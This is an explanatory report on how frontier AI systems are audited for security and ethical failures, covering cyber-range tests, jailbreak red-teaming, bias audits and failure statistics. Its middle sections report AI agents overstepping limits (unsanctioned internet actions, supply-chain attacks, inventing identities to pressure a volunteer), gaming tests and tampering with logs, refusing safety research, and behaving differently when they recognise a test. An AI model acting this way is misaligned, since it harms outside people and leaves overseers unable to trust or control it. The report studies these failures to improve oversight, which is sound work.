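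Redaction is a harder problem because it can leave the public with a conclusion and no way to check it. An evaluator who has read the full text can judge the cuts. In March, METR (2026) compared the original and published versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. This kind of review helps guard against a company that removes embarrassing passages and calls them secret. But readers still have to trust the evaluator, and even a careful evaluator may not mention every cut. METR says that companies removed several interesting details supporting the main claims of its *Frontier Risk Report*, and that the report does not note each removal.

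Giving the full report to someone who can act on it would help. OpenAI says that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the complete reports and can question the evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues would also send unredacted reports to regulators in some cases. A regulator is the better recipient when the problem lies with the company's leaders. In the EU, the AI Office could probably get such a report under its existing power to demand information.

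## How auditors check for safety breaches

A safety audit can examine what a model can do, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, whether it misbehaves without being asked to, and how well the company manages the risks. No single test covers all of this. For example, testers measure hacking ability best with the safeguards off, but must turn them on to check whether they work. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from AISI, which mainly tests models, and METR, which has also examined companies.

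### What a model can do

To test a model's abilities, auditors start with a specific harm, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. AISI, for example, could test whether a model would be able to take over a small company's network once an attacker had got it inside.

AISI then needed a task that resembled this harm. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and find a hidden string of characters. These test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker must chain dozens of steps across several machines. To test the whole chain, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Going from a first look around the network to full control takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

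Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A low score may only mean that they gave the model poor tools or stopped it too early. AISI told the models to attack, gave them access to the network and let each run use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker with more time and money could probably get better results with it than AISI did.

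AISI counts how many of the 32 steps each run completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also counts the runs that end in a complete takeover:

| Model | When AISI reported the result | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
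| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The higher figure comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which does not explain the change. With only ten runs, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also solved a second simulated network, which the first checkpoint had never solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both checkpoints had the same name, so an auditor who tested only the first would have underestimated the model.

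Grading also involves checking how the model got its result. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Its staff therefore read the records of the runs, so that a model does not get credit for an answer it reached by breaking the rules of the task. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it can't be certain, because the most successful cheating would be the hardest to spot.

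The comparison with people is less precise than the scores. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. AISI also has a collection of shorter tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these tasks to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May the method had reached its limit, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models.

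In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it access. The test network, The Last Ones, had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model could breach a well-defended network.

By December, AISI had tested models on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that had taken it five months to build. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to take it over, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that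 it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several conditions made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching and that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration error had also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

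AISI regards its results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve them. For the same reasons, a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested.

### What a model adds to what people can already do

A model that can help with something dangerous may add little risk if people could do the same thing with a search engine. To measure the added risk, researchers need a control group that does the same work without the model.

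*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers randomly gave 153 novices access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same laboratory tasks, which together modeled the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not by enough to rule out chance.

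Without the control group, the researchers would have known only that about one in twenty novices succeeded with the help of AI, which might have sounded alarming. Random assignment also matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from people who don't.

The British government had given a more worrying picture two months earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. Both accounts may be right, because AI may help with some procedures and not others, and answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. A laboratory trial is better evidence of how dangerous an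 AI system is than a knowledge test.

But such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, after companies had released better ones. Their results don't show how much a model from late 2026 would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist, who may get more out of the same answers than a novice.

### Whether the safeguards hold

To test safeguards, AISI's red team looks especially for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules that works generally rather than for only one question, and records how long the search takes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, that time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The team still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

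Measuring how long attackers take to find a jailbreak is more useful than recording a pass or a failure. If every system fails, auditors can't distinguish a weak filter from a strong one, and a company can't show that its filter has improved. But the time depends on the attackers' skill and tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours a human expert needs are a less reliable measure of how well a system would resist a well-equipped attacker.

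Open models are a separate problem, because users control the weights and can remove many of the protections. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of such a model by filtering its training data. In October AISI reported that this worked well for protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training by a user. Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, so the safeguards on closed models may mainly give defenders some time to prepare for hacking.

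A red team can't decide how strong a safeguard has to be, because that depends on who might attack it. A safeguard that takes several hours to break may discourage a bored teenager, but the delay would matter little to a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. The company might also detect and ban an attacker during those hours, but an auditor would have to test its monitoring separately to find out.

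### How a model behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave

Auditors test a model's behaviour by giving it a legitimate task, leaving open a forbidden way to do it, and reading the record of what the model did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research. An open refusal is not sabotage, but it could also slow the research down, so auditors have to decide beforehand how to count it.

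In December 2025, the UK government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The next summer, AISI found such behaviour by accident while comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

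Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would take such actions again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. It left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

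The conditions were also unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but, as OpenAI noted, did not specify how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since an agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

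AISI could reconstruct the agents' actions but not their beliefs. It wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that knowingly deceives a stranger is more worrying than one that thinks the stranger is part of an exercise, but the records of the two could look much the same.

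In September AISI published a test that drew on information from earlier incidents. AISI measured, this time entirely in simulation, how often models would carry out a supply-chain attack that was outside the scope of their task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

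AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, so unclear instructions were not the only cause. Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

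Two conditions limit the result. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this kind of behaviour. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it, which AISI considers the main limitation, according to Help Net Security. The 29.2% is therefore better read as evidence that Astra was more willing than its predecessors to overstep in this kind of task. It is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack somebody.

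OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable result in other settings. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions while browsing and doing office work. The two findings are compatible, since a model may be more careful with a customer's files and more ruthless in a hacking exercise. An auditor who combined them into one score for good behaviour would hide this difference. OpenAI also concedes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

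AISI knew what to look for in September because it had seen something similar in July. It thinks it can scale up this method considerably, but says auditors also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

### How the company manages the risk

An auditor has to look at how a company uses and monitors its own models to find out whether anyone there would notice if a model misbehaved, or would have the means to stop it. Tests of the model don't show this.

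METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR studied what the models could do, whether they behaved as their developers intended and how the companies monitored them.

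The strength of the review is that it considers a model's capabilities together with the company's monitoring. A very capable model may be fairly safe if the company watches it closely, and poor monitoring may not lead to harm while a company's models are weak. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. A regulator cannot infer from this conclusion how likely such a deployment is.

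Within about two months, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack differed slightly from what METR had described, because the agents were working on a test that OpenAI had given them. But they coordinated for days without permission before OpenAI realised what was happening, so METR's concern looks well founded. However, METR's review covered a period that ended in March, so it could not have shown how OpenAI would run a particular test in July.

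The August investigation of that attack had a narrower subject and more detailed evidence. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They could reconstruct the order of events from the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

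The investigators could also follow individual agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that suspected another of uploading malicious data and decided not to take part. A count of successful attacks would not have revealed this decision, which shows that the agents did not all behave alike.

Auditors who rely on agents' transcripts have to compare them with other evidence, preferably logs on machines that the agents cannot reach, because transcripts can be faked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

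The investigators could establish much more about the agents than about OpenAI's management, because OpenAI had limited the investigation to a single week that excluded the alarm its staff had dismissed in June. A reader commenting on the report criticised OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement, though not of the investigators. They learned a good deal about that week in six days, but an investigation of the company's decisions would have had to start with the earlier warnings.

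Even with a wider scope, the investigators would have needed a standard for judging those decisions. In October AISI set out the technical practices that it thinks frontier companies most urgently need, and it plans to develop them further with industry. Until companies and auditors agree on such practices, an auditor can establish that staff dismissed an alarm, but must largely rely on its own judgement to decide whether a competent company would have acted on it.

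## How auditors check for ethical breaches

Ethical findings are easier to dispute than security findings. If an auditor shows that a model can take over a corporate network, few people will deny that this is dangerous. But suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool recommends 48% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Two people can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the tool is unfair, because one cares about equal results and the other about whether the tool applied the same rule to everyone.

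Sometimes the law sets the norm an auditor should apply. American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that employers are liable for both, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Disparate treatment means treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a sufficient business reason. The law also sets tests for the use of personal data, such as whether people consented to it. An auditor can ask the developer for consent records and prompt the model to see whether it reveals private details from its training data.

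Legal tests can change, though. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that in December the Justice Department dropped it as a ground of liability for organisations that receive federal money, while New York State wrote it expressly into its human rights law. An auditor who reports the same selection rates to state and federal officials could now find that only the state officials are interested.

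Auditors have no settled test for manipulation, emotional dependence or political slant. If a companion chatbot urges a lonely user to stay a little longer, people will disagree about whether this is kind or exploitative. Auditors can count how often this happens when users say goodbye, but they have no accepted limit to compare the count with. They can still publish the count and the conversations behind it, so that readers can apply their own standards.

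### Paired tests and impact ratios

In a paired test, the auditor gives a system two inputs that differ only in the person's group. Suppose she runs 1,000 CVs through a hiring tool twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The tool accepts both versions of 400 CVs and rejects both versions of 540. In 45 cases it accepts only the man's version, and in 15 only the woman's. If the tool were unbiased, the 60 split decisions should divide about evenly. A division as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen by chance in fewer than one test in 1,000, so the auditor has good evidence that the name affects the tool's decisions.

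The impact ratio compares results for real groups of applicants by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 48% of men, the ratio for women is 30/48, or 0.625. By custom, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) traces this "four-fifths rule" to federal guidelines and stresses that it is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor can replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

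The two methods can disagree, so a careful auditor would use both. In the paired test above, the tool accepted 44.5% of the CVs under men's names and 41.5% under women's. The ratio is 0.93, which easily passes the four-fifths rule even though the tool clearly favoured men. The reverse can happen when a tool ignores names but marks down employment gaps. Changing the name would then make no difference, but the impact ratio could still be low if more women in the pool had taken time off to raise children.

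An auditor should also check whether the ratio compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 92% of another, the acceptance rates are close, with a ratio of 0.94, but the second group's rejection rate is four times as high.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a hiring tool

A hiring tool only scores or selects applicants, but a general-purpose chatbot has no selection rate until somebody uses it to select people. The chatbot's developer usually doesn't know who applied or who got the job, so an auditor who wants an impact ratio has to get the data from the employer.

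Paired tests are easier to run on a chatbot, but the auditor has to choose which of an enormous number of tasks to test, and a chatbot that shows no bias when assessing CVs may still show it when giving advice about rent or bail. Businesses also give the same model different instructions, which can change its behaviour. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, the auditor has to repeat every pair to separate bias from ordinary variation.

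The auditor then has to score the answers. It takes judgement to decide whether a reference letter for a woman is less warm than the one for a man, and the people or AI systems doing the scoring may be biased themselves. Some differences are also appropriate, since a man and a woman who ask about the same symptom may need different medical advice. So an honest report would describe how the model ranked CVs for a particular kind of job under particular instructions, and would avoid calling the model "unbiased".

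### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which are an easier case than frontier systems. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

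Few employers published anything. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The study found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but it can't show that they broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases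 where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the city does not require employers to act on a bad result, but employers have a motive not to publish one because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation. The study's figures are what one would expect if employers hid bad results, but they don't prove that employers did so.

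In a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less flattering result is easier to reconcile with the earlier figure than it seems, because the earlier study counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%.

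Many of the audits were also poor evidence. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the model or its training data. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit with little or no data from its own hiring. In some audits that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results showed nothing about the tool.

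Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 480 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.83. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 400 out of 1,200 and the ratio to 0.69. If all 200 were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this is an extreme case. When they assumed that the missing applicants belonged to the various groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

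The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits.)

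The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it would not research why complaints were so rare. Enforcement may still improve. In September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026).

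New York's experience is mainly a warning about the design of the law. Employers could decide that it did not cover them, keep quiet about bad results and expect no inspection. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish and archive them all in one place. This would make selective publication harder, but employers could still claim that the law did not cover their tools. Coverage should be less of a problem for laws on frontier models, because the Illinois audit law defines it by computing power and revenue, which outsiders can at least estimate.

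*States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's Local Law 144 but, unlike New York's, requires employers only to notify people about automated hiring tools, not to audit them. The law takes effect in October 2027. Notices are cheaper than audits, but a candidate who receives one still can't tell whether the tool is fair.

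### China's state-set tests

In China the state decides which norms an AI service must meet. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It lists 31 types of risk. These include political sensitivity, violence and discrimination, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. When a model's outputs are sampled, at least 90% of the sample must be free of all 31 risks.

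The standard also bars companies from training on a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". Companies need people's consent to train on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information.

Companies test their models with banks of questions. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions gives these minimum sizes and pass marks for two of the banks, alongside the main one:

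| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 types of risk | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled outputs free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 285 refusals in a sample of 300 |
| Legitimate questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 15 refusals in a sample of 300 |

The last bank is sensible because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse everything. But if the questions were spread evenly over the 31 types of risk, a model could fail every question on three types, including discrimination, and still pass the 90% mark with a score of 90.3%. A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this.

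Officials also test models directly, in several rounds, when a company registers a public chatbot, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Euronews (2024) reported that officials asked about political topics and President Xi Jinping, and that China's most popular chatbots refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. One company failed the first round without knowing why and had to guess what to change. This happened before the present standard, but it suggests that officials may apply criteria that companies cannot read in advance. Passing depends partly on good coaching, which specialised agencies now provide, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

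As an audit, the Chinese system is more complete than New York's. It has numerical pass marks, it penalises too many refusals as well as too few, and a company that fails can't launch its product. But a well-designed audit can enforce a bad norm as effectively as a good one. Many countries would accept China's rules on discrimination and consent, but its political rules protect the government from criticism. The 90% mark combines both kinds of rule, so a foreign customer can't tell from a pass whether the model treats people fairly or merely avoids politically sensitive subjects.

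### Political bias in the United States

The US government is also interested in the political views that models express. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has more recently signalled that it may act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their products a deceptive practice.

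An auditor could adapt the paired test to look for political bias. She might ask a model for a speech praising a Republican policy and another praising a Democratic one, then compare their length, warmth and number of warnings. If the model wrote one speech and refused the other, that would be worth reporting. But two policies are never as alike as two copies of a CV, and when the evidence for one is stronger, a model that praises both equally may be less accurate. Truthfulness and neutrality can therefore conflict. Somebody has to decide which matters more, and if government officials decide, they are judging political speech.

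The Cato Institute objects to this on free-speech grounds. It argues that people develop and use AI for many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects, and that a president could punish a company whose model he considered "too woke" or guilty of spreading misinformation. The company could hardly challenge the punishment in court if the government kept its reasons secret. Cato is generally sceptical of regulation, but supporters of strict safety rules could share this worry, since the next president may have different ideas about what counts as bias.

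The objection applies more strongly to China, where a chatbot has to pass the political test before the public can use it. The American measures are much narrower. The 2025 order covers what the government buys, and any customer may choose a product that suits it. The FTC would also have a fair case against a company that advertised a neutral model but secretly trained it to favour one party, since the company would have broken its own promise, though the case would be much weaker if the company had never promised neutrality. The safest approach for an auditor is probably to publish the questions and answers without a pass mark, so that voters and customers can judge the slant for themselves.

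### Whether frontier audits should cover civil rights

Most plans for auditing frontier models leave out all these questions. Broadband Breakfast reports that a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, co-written by Miranda Bogen, criticises the industry's proposals because they mostly target catastrophic risk and so may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Bogen earlier co-authored research showing that Facebook's ad delivery system could lead to biased results. The same criticism applies to American legislation such as the Illinois audit law, which covers only very large harms.

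One argument for limiting audits to catastrophic risks is the size of the harm. A California Assembly paper contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decisions with those of frontier models, which it calls speculative and remote but possibly catastrophic. The frontier risks seem less speculative since the break-in at Hugging Face, which strengthens the case for checking them first. Auditors are also scarce, and expertise in biological weapons is little help in measuring bias in reference letters. A narrow audit is also easier to agree on. Republicans and Democrats both want to keep AI from helping to build a biological weapon, but they disagree about disparate impact, so a bill that covered both subjects might not pass.

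Supporters of a narrow scope can also argue that discrimination depends on how people use a model, so it is better to audit the employer or landlord who uses it. The law already covers them. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, under a law separate from the state's law on catastrophic risk.

But that Illinois rule does not require a bias audit, so it helps only if somebody notices the discrimination. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot calculate a selection rate. New York's experience also shows that an employer's auditor may learn little when a vendor controls the model. If thousands of employers build their tools on the same frontier model, a bias in that model can affect applicants at all of them, and the model's developer is in the best position to find and correct it.

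The scarcity of auditors is a good reason not to make one team check for both catastrophic risk and discrimination, but it does not justify skipping either check. A developer could have a separate team run paired tests for discrimination on a few common uses, such as ranking CVs or screening tenants, and publish the results for each checkpoint it sells. This would cost far less than building a simulated corporate network. Employers would still need to calculate impact ratios, since only they know whom they hired. Lawmakers could require the paired tests in a separate law, so that a dispute over civil rights would not delay audits for catastrophic risk.

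## What a clean result leaves open, and the harm that tests can do

An auditor can run every test properly and still pass a model that later causes harm. The fault may be too rare to appear in the tests, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or the company may change the model afterwards. These limits apply to human and AI auditors alike. Tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with them, as several companies admitted in the summer of 2026.

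### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that she sees no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could be, she looks for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so n × p is about 3 and

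p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in n independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the auditor can't tell from these runs. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean runs.

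A clean result from a handful of runs means very little. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed a takeover of AISI's simulated corporate network in ten attempts, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%, so it could have had a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt.

Serious failures can be very rare. Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, even if they overlooked nothing.

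### Why test cases are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses the auditor cares about. They almost never are, because auditors write test cases themselves or take them from a standard collection. Users write in many languages, upload odd files, carry on conversations for hours and connect the model to software the auditor has never heard of.

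Suppose 10% of real conversations are very long, and the model fails in 5% of those but never in shorter ones. An auditor who runs 1,000 short conversations will see no failures and calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. The true rate is 0.5%, which is 50,000 failures a day if the model has 10 million conversations a day. Running more short conversations would make her more confident while moving her limit further below the true rate.

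Attackers make this worse because they look for a prompt that works and then share it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors both to cover a representative range of real-world inputs and to test the safeguards under strong attack. These tests measure different things, so a red team's 20% success rate does not show that 20% of customers will get a dangerous answer.

Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that models' failure rates may differ partly because testers did not find the version of a scenario most likely to make a particular model fail. It adds that even a striking failure is evidence about real use only if a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model behaves the same way in an audit as outside one.

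### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Tests tend to contain clues, such as tidy formatting, an invented company or a question from a well-known benchmark. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use. The models did best when working as agents, and tended to overestimate the chance that they were being tested. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

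A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. Abdelnabi and Salem write in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. An auditor who finds signs that a model suspected a test therefore knows that the result is unreliable, but not necessarily whether it makes the model look better or worse than it is.

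Models also react to who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce published a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*. The researchers ran Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model the user's email address. They made up 280 user profiles with a name, an email address and a short professional background, in four groups of 70:

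- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the general public.

Every "user" then gave the model the same tasks, about 100 of each kind, so any consistent difference had to come from the profile. The table compares the well-known AI people with the general public:

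| What the model had to do | Average difference for well-known AI people |
|---|---|
| Choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then say how sure it was that it would really act that way | 1.4 percentage points less sure |
| Estimate its chance of solving a very hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade an answer from 1 to 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| Respond to a request that might or might not be harmful | About the same rate of refusal, but it reasoned before answering 10 percentage points more often |

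These average effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model was 5 points less sure of its own conduct and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. It treated another well-known figure with 14 points more suspicion than the general public. The researchers stress that these differences imply nothing about the people themselves and that nobody seems to have intended them.

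The invented employees moved the results in the same direction as the famous ones, but by less. In another experiment, the researchers gave invented AI company employees the job of testing Claude for bad behaviour. This lowered the model's confidence too, sometimes by more than a famous name did. An auditor who logs in with her work address may therefore get slightly different answers than a customer would.

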